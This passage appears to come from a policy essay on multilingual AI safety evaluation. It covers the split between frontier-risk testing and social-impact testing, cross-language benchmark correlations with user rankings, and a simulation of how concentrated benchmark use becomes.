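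The language in benchmarks also differs from the language people use. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) notes that users in the Global South often mix languages, such as Hindi and English, while developers design many safety filters in English and check them on well-resourced languages. Lemofouet and colleagues found that mixing languages tends to make safeguards less reliable. A test written entirely in formal Hindi could therefore overstate how well a model protects people in Delhi.

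### National security and everyday harms

Evaluators also differ in which harms they look for. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They graded the evaluation of seven subjects, including bias, privacy, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs and the working conditions of content moderators, on a scale from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

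Part of this difference comes from how the team collected its sources. It found most of the outside evaluations by searching for the seven subjects, so a study of bias was certain to cover bias, while a developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out. The trend over time is better evidence. Developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact has declined, and one interviewee from a commercial developer called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. The interviewee also said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation.

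Reuel and colleagues excluded the reports that developers had produced with UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, because these dealt with subjects such as biological security. This reflects a division in the field between evaluators that companies give access to models before release, who tend to study weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, and the academics and charities who study most of the social effects from outside the companies. UK AISI, however, also works on manipulation and bad advice.

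Public money follows a similar pattern. In the EU's tender for technical help, the lots for cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control were each worth at least 1.5 times as much as the lot for manipulation. Of the 134 benchmarks in the Evidently AI registry that met Cebrian and colleagues' criteria for openness, 13 were about fairness or bias and four about toxic language. Multilingual benchmarks use news, which anyone can collect for free, more often than they cover subjects such as health, where a test needs doctors. Wu and colleagues found that 17 per cent used news and 13.3 per cent social media, but only 4.5 per cent covered health and 3.8 per cent law.

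Institutes in rich countries have good reason to concentrate on weapons and cyber attacks, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen or shut down a power grid would endanger people everywhere. If British specialists test for this competently and publish the result, Kenya's institute gains little by repeating the work. But they are unlikely to check whether an agent falls for a scam aimed at users of Kenyan mobile money. In the Network's test of agents, the only new tasks were the ten that Kenya's staff wrote.

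This division of labour works less well for safeguards than for abilities. A model's knowledge of chemistry is much the same whichever language the question is in, but it may reveal that knowledge more readily in some languages than in others. Specialists could test the ability once, in English, and other institutes could check whether the safeguards hold in their own languages. The Network's 2026 guide leaves out attempts to break safeguards, so it is most useful for ability tests, which need the least repetition across languages.

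### The case for common tests

Cebrian and colleagues, who are fairly sympathetic to concentration, say that widely used benchmarks make results comparable and easier to reproduce. If Nigeria and Brazil each write their own test, and a model scores 70 on Nigeria's and 80 on Brazil's, nobody can tell from the scores whether the model works better in Brazil or Brazil's test was easier.

Few people know how to write good tests, and pooling their skills may prevent bad ones. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues (2025), which found that more than half had a disputed definition of what they measured or none at all. Tests also go out of date. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that a popular benchmark lasts 2.6 years on average before it becomes too easy for models. A country that wants its own benchmark would have to pay for a new one about that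 often.

People in different countries also ask for similar things. Wu and colleagues sorted 10,000 requests in each of six languages and found that writing tasks were the most common in all six, at 30 to 45 per cent. Commonsense questions and programming usually came next. This supports testing the same skills everywhere, although the six languages were all major ones and the requests came from two sites used mainly for research. People who ask for the same kind of help, such as with writing a letter, may also need very different results.

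The evidence on translation is mixed. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which, for most low-resource languages, translating messages into English before checking them for toxic language worked better than using a multilingual checker. They also describe LionGuard 2, a filter for Singapore that covers local harms and the local mixture of English with other languages. It outperformed commercial filters across 17 benchmarks, and its developers found that crudely translated training data made it worse. English-language tools may be good enough when a harm is still recognisable in translation.

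A country could save most of the cost of testing if models that did well in English also did well in its own language. To test a related idea, Wu and colleagues ranked 30 models by their benchmark scores in Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian, and compared these rankings with one from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that a benchmark's ranking matched the users' ranking, and 0 that the two were unrelated.

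| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Correlation with users' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM, school maths | Translated from English | 0.71 to 0.86 |
| ARC, school science | Translated from English | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| Global MMLU, general knowledge | Translated from English, with corrections | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | Machine-translated from English | 0.30 to 0.47 |
| XQuAD, reading | Translated from English | 0.11 to 0.30 |
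| CMMLU, general knowledge | Chinese exams | 0.68 (Chinese only) |

These results fit Singh and colleagues' count of culture-bound questions. Translation works well for maths and science questions but not for general knowledge. In Chinese, the local exam questions matched users' preferences much better than the two translated versions of MMLU did (0.47 and 0.49). Some of that advantage could be luck, because the comparison covers only 30 models and one local benchmark. The figures also compare benchmarks with users' votes, so they are only indirect evidence on whether English scores predict scores in other languages.

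Even a perfect correlation would not show that a model is good enough to use. Suppose three models answer 95, 90 and 85 per cent of questions about medicine doses correctly in English, and 60, 55 and 50 per cent in Hausa. A health ministry could use the English scores to identify the best of the three, but it should not approve any of them for Hausa speakers. The gap between models can also change, as it did between Gemma and the best closed models in the African benchmarks.

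If common tests are not enough, the obvious remedy is to write more local ones. Cebrian and colleagues used a simulation to examine whether new benchmarks would make the field less concentrated. At each step, an evaluator either publishes a new benchmark, with probability γ, or picks an existing one. The chance of picking a particular benchmark is proportional to A^1.5 × e^(−βO), where A is the benchmark's past popularity, O is a penalty that grows each time someone uses the benchmark, and β is how much evaluators mind overused tests. If β is zero, a benchmark with a popularity of 100 is 125 times as likely to be picked as one with a popularity of 4, although it is only 25 times as popular.

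When almost no new benchmarks appear, one test comes to dominate, however much evaluators dislike overused ones. This dominance collapses once the rate of new benchmarks, γ, reaches about 1 in 10,000 steps. Changing β makes little difference. The threshold is hard to take literally, because each run had 10,000 steps and would produce only about one new benchmark at that rate, which seems too few to break up a monopoly.

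A more serious limitation is that the simulation measures concentration among tests, not among the institutions that write them. If Google and Stanford published all the new benchmarks, people would use a wider range of tests, but the same two institutions would still choose the questions. The number of benchmarks has risen quickly since 2021, but Cebrian and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in concentration. For it to fall, new tests would have to come from new places, and people elsewhere would have to use them.

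Institutes can also share methods without sharing every question. Those in Nairobi and Seoul could run the same software, repeat each test the same number of times and report uncertainty in the same way. A common set of maths and science questions would let them compare models across languages. Singh and colleagues recommend scoring questions that depend on culture separately from those that do not, and the two institutes could likewise give separate scores for their local questions on medicine and fraud. The local scores would not be comparable between the two countries, but a Kenyan ministry choosing a chatbot for its clinics has little need to know how it would perform in Seoul.
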